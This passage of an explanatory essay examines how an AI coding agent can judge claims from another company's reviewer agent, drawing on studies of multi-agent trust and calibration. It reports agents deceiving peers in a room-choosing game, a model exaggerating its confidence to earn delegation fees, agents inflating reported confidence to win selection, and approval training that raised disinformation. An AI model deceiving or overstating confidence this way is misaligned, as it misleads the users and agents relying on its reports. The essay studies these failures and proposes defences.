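A receiver can also learn by acting. In 15 of the scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more initially but revealed how reliable a partner was, which saved more later. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice every time, Claude Sonnet 5 made it once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. But in seven matched cases that offered the information as a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time.

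The coding agent could learn in this way by sending 1% of payments through the module first. If gains and losses are proportional to the number of payments, and a failure at full scale means a loss of 9, the trial loses only 0.006 on average. If the trial reveals whether the module works, the coding agent gets nearly all the value of a perfect check. A one-week trial would still miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

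### What wrongful distrust costs

A coding agent loses G when it rejects a safe module and L when it releases a faulty one. The first loss is easier to overlook because nothing visibly fails. If L is 1, a coding agent that refuses to act on any unchecked message from this reviewer gives up an average of 0.68 per module and never finds out that it is too strict.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied a game in which too much or too little trust could be fatal. Each of four agents knew one part of a password, and the team escaped if someone volunteered the full password. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that volunteered a wrong password died, but if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random.

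When a teammate had always been right in earlier games, four of the six models made 60% to 85% fewer checks than versions of themselves without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checks, from 6.2 per game to 5.7. It came last in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths were due to indecision. The rules of this game penalize delay heavily, so more checking could help where waiting does little harm.

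Agents can also lose by doubting an honest warning. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth most to an agent that had the room to itself, and agents that entered the fourth lost a point. One agent knew which room was bad, but the others didn't know that anyone did. In the 79 games where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced doubts about its warning entered the bad room, compared with 21% of the rest.

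The doubts were reasonable, since an agent that wanted a food room to itself could have written the same warning. In 73% of all games, the informed agent steered others towards the bad room, misled them or failed to warn them. Some models doubted more than others, so the doubts may not explain the whole difference.

In another version, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was bad, without identifying that agent. At least one uninformed agent entered the bad room in only 1 of 229 honest games, compared with 88% of honest games in the original version. The agents now had a reason to think the sender could know what it claimed to know. A reviewer can give the coding agent a similar reason by stating what the reviewer had access to.

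Receivers that trust too readily are also common. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that when all of a model's peers were wrong, the rate at which it abandoned right answers rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all its peers were right, the rate at which it corrected wrong answers rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Telling a receiver to trust more or less would therefore reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

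### Five ways of judging compared

The coding agent can use any of the five approaches to estimate p. The table compares what they require and where they fail.

| | Commitment | Interpretation | Incentives | Inspection | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The message and the later outcome | Many answers, ideally from separate copies | What the sender and its operator stand to gain | Activations, reasoning text or a belief record | Past claims and their outcomes |
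| Cost | Low, unless a breach leads to a dispute | Several extra questions per claim | Low for reasoning, higher for payments and audits | High, with a new readout for each model | Logging, plus checks on a sample of claims |
| Speed | Instant to record, slow to settle | Minutes | Instant if the interests are known | Fast in use, slow to set up | Fast for known senders, slow for new ones |
| What it misses | The risk of a breach before it happens | A false belief that the sender holds sincerely | Honest errors, and models that ignore their incentives | Whether the agent acts on what it represents | A first lie, or an unannounced new version |
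| How a sender can game it | Make claims that nobody can settle | Give coherent answers that all overstate its confidence | Hide an interest | Publish a false record or readout | Earn trust on small claims, then lie about a large one |
| Sender's privacy | Reveals only the claim | Reveals more of its views | Reveals contracts and payments | May expose instructions and customers' data | Reveals past work and mistakes |

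The coding agent needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on. It can start with the method that takes the least effort and stop once further evidence is unlikely to change its decision. With a stranger, it can record a commitment and consider the stranger's incentives immediately, but it has no track record and probably no access to activations. A reviewer that refuses to share its internal state may just be protecting its customers, so a refusal is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

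### Attaching a confidence level

Senders can make their messages easier to judge. Instead of "safe to deploy", the reviewer could write that the module has a 93% chance of running for 30 days without a failed payment, and that all 212 tests pass on this version. It could link to the log and add that no test covers payments that cross midnight at month-end, where a duplicate charge would prove its claim wrong.

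The coding agent can compare the 93% directly with its threshold, provided it knows what the number refers to. Xia, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) that a confidence signal can change its meaning as it passes between components. A reviewer might be 93% sure that it has read the relevant files, and a coordinating agent might pass this on as a 93% chance that the module works. So the message should specify which claim the number describes and whose estimate it is.

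Stated confidence can help receivers if it is related to accuracy. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to use their peers' scores in debates. The training rewarded right answers, high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. In 15 of 16 comparisons that started from equally varied sets of answers, these models did better than models trained only to pick the best answer, typically by about one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of debate, that weighting answers by confidence moves a group towards the truth, but only if more confident answers are more often right.

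That condition often fails for models without such training. In the debates that *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined, answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time. A coding agent that acted only on the more confident answers would have done slightly worse than one that acted on the less confident ones. Confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in the first, but only 0.10 with correctness.

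Stated confidence is less informative when the sender gains from being believed. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. Although they told the model its true chance of success on each task, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

The model then answered real maths questions. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more were right 86.8% of the time outside the game, but only 74.0% of the time in it. A receiver with a threshold of 0.8 should therefore act on these reports outside the game but not in it.

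Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's exaggeration eliminated 68% of what a trusting user could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user that knew exactly how the model exaggerated would still bear 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer separated easy tasks from hard ones.

Builders of multi-agent systems create this incentive when they use confidence to select agents or arguments. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that admit arguments to a debate based on confidence, and others that send each query to the cheapest agent whose confidence is above a threshold. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in groups of six agents competing for two places. When selection depended on reported confidence, agents raised their reports by an average of 0.218,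 and 95.8% of eligible agents moved past the cut-off.

A squared-error penalty reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cut-off, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is small, yet the exaggeration can get an agent selected. The researchers' remedy is to deduct the value of being selected from the agent's payment and to audit a random sample of all claims, including those of agents that were not selected. When a tool showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report, this remedy reduced crossings from 75.3% to about 2% or less. It doesn't require access to the agents' private estimates, but it does require knowing how much selection is worth to them, which a coding agent rarely knows about another company's reviewer.

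### Attaching evidence and sources

Evidence helps a receiver that checks it but can mislead one that doesn't. Casey and colleagues compared two ways of making a model honest in their game. One led to longer warnings, which 4% of receivers openly doubted, and none entered the bad room. The other led to one-line warnings, which 37% doubted, and at least one receiver entered the bad room in 22% of games. The methods may have differed in other ways, but receivers evidently found the longer warnings easier to believe.

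A dishonest sender can also write long messages, and peers' reasoning misled Hao and colleagues' agents slightly more often than it corrected them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that grade answers. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models persuaded people most when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate.

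The receiver, or a program acting for it, has to open the sources a message cites. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim includes a type and the exact location of its evidence. A program compares a claim about a stored value with that value. If a claim interprets a passage, a separate model checks it using only the claim and the passage, so the rest of the sender's argument can't influence the model. In one example, the system rejects an agent's claim to have emailed a report because it can't retrieve the source the agent cited.

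A source is weak evidence if the sender wrote it. *PCM* (2026) proposes a message protocol in which a claim counts as proven only if records written by another party establish exactly what it states. The sender's own reports, even combined, are not enough. The coding agent could apply this standard by accepting a test log from an independent build server and treating the reviewer's own summary as another claim that needs proof.

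The order in which a receiver reads a message also affects its judgement. *The Civilization Framework* proposes splitting a message into two layers. The first contains only the question, which the receiver investigates before recording its own view. It then opens the second, which contains the sender's evidence and conclusion. This is more work for the receiver, but it can't anchor its first judgement on the sender's answer. The extra work would be worthwhile for a payment module but probably not for a change to a code comment.

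If the sender says what would prove its claim wrong, the receiver knows which check to run. Suppose the reviewer names the month-end case, and only 5% of faulty modules would pass a test that covers it, compared with 30% for the general tests. If a failure counts as a loss of 9, the new test is worth 0.73, about twice as much as the general tests. A strategic reviewer could instead name a test that it knows the module will pass, so the coding agent should consider how likely a faulty module would be to fail it. None of these experiments tested whether such statements help language-model receivers.

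### Why good signs stop working

Confidence, detail and cited sources are proxies for a claim's accuracy. Each becomes less informative once senders learn that receivers reward it. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful and right 95% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 70% of the time. Careful reviewers write detailed messages 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, so a detailed message is right 90% of the time. A coding agent that acts only on messages at least 86% likely to be right learns to act on detailed ones.

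The operators of careless reviewers notice this and keep the versions whose messages get accepted. Soon their reviewers write detailed messages 80% of the time too, but are no more accurate than before. A detailed message is now right only 82.5% of the time, so the coding agent should no longer act on it. This can happen without any operator intending it or any reviewer knowing that it is misleading anyone.

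In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train senders on their readers' choices. Two models with 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on factual descriptions. Simulated readers saw pairs of messages without the descriptions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the models to produce the preferred messages and, in one version, also to predict the readers' comments. Another model then compared new messages with the facts. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem, before training and after training that included the comments.

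| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The study also measured populist rhetoric and unsafe encouragement, which brought the total to ten combinations of model and problem. The problem became more common in nine of them, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, so training on approval doesn't always make a sender less accurate. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

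Switching the receiver to a different model may not make it harder to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained senders against a single Llama receiver and found that they also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen receivers. A coding agent could therefore be persuaded by a reviewer whose messages were shaped by how quite different agents reacted.

Some of this selection happens before a model becomes an agent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. Developers who select models by such scores favour those that don't express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues propose changing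 the scoring of the main benchmarks so that they no longer penalise admitting uncertainty.

Agreement between agents can lose its value in the same way. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that if a group agrees because its members flatter one another or because one agent dominates, optimising for agreement makes the problem worse. A company that rewards its reviewers for reaching a consensus should expect them to agree more often, whether or not the modules improve.

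Training can make a proxy more reliable if the reward depends on the facts. Zhu and colleagues rewarded confidence only when it matched correctness, whereas El and Zou rewarded whatever readers liked. A coding agent can't choose how another company trains its reviewer, but it can choose which reviewers to hire. If it checks a random sample of claims, including some from plain or hesitant messages, and renews contracts based on the results, a more convincing style won't by itself earn a reviewer more work.
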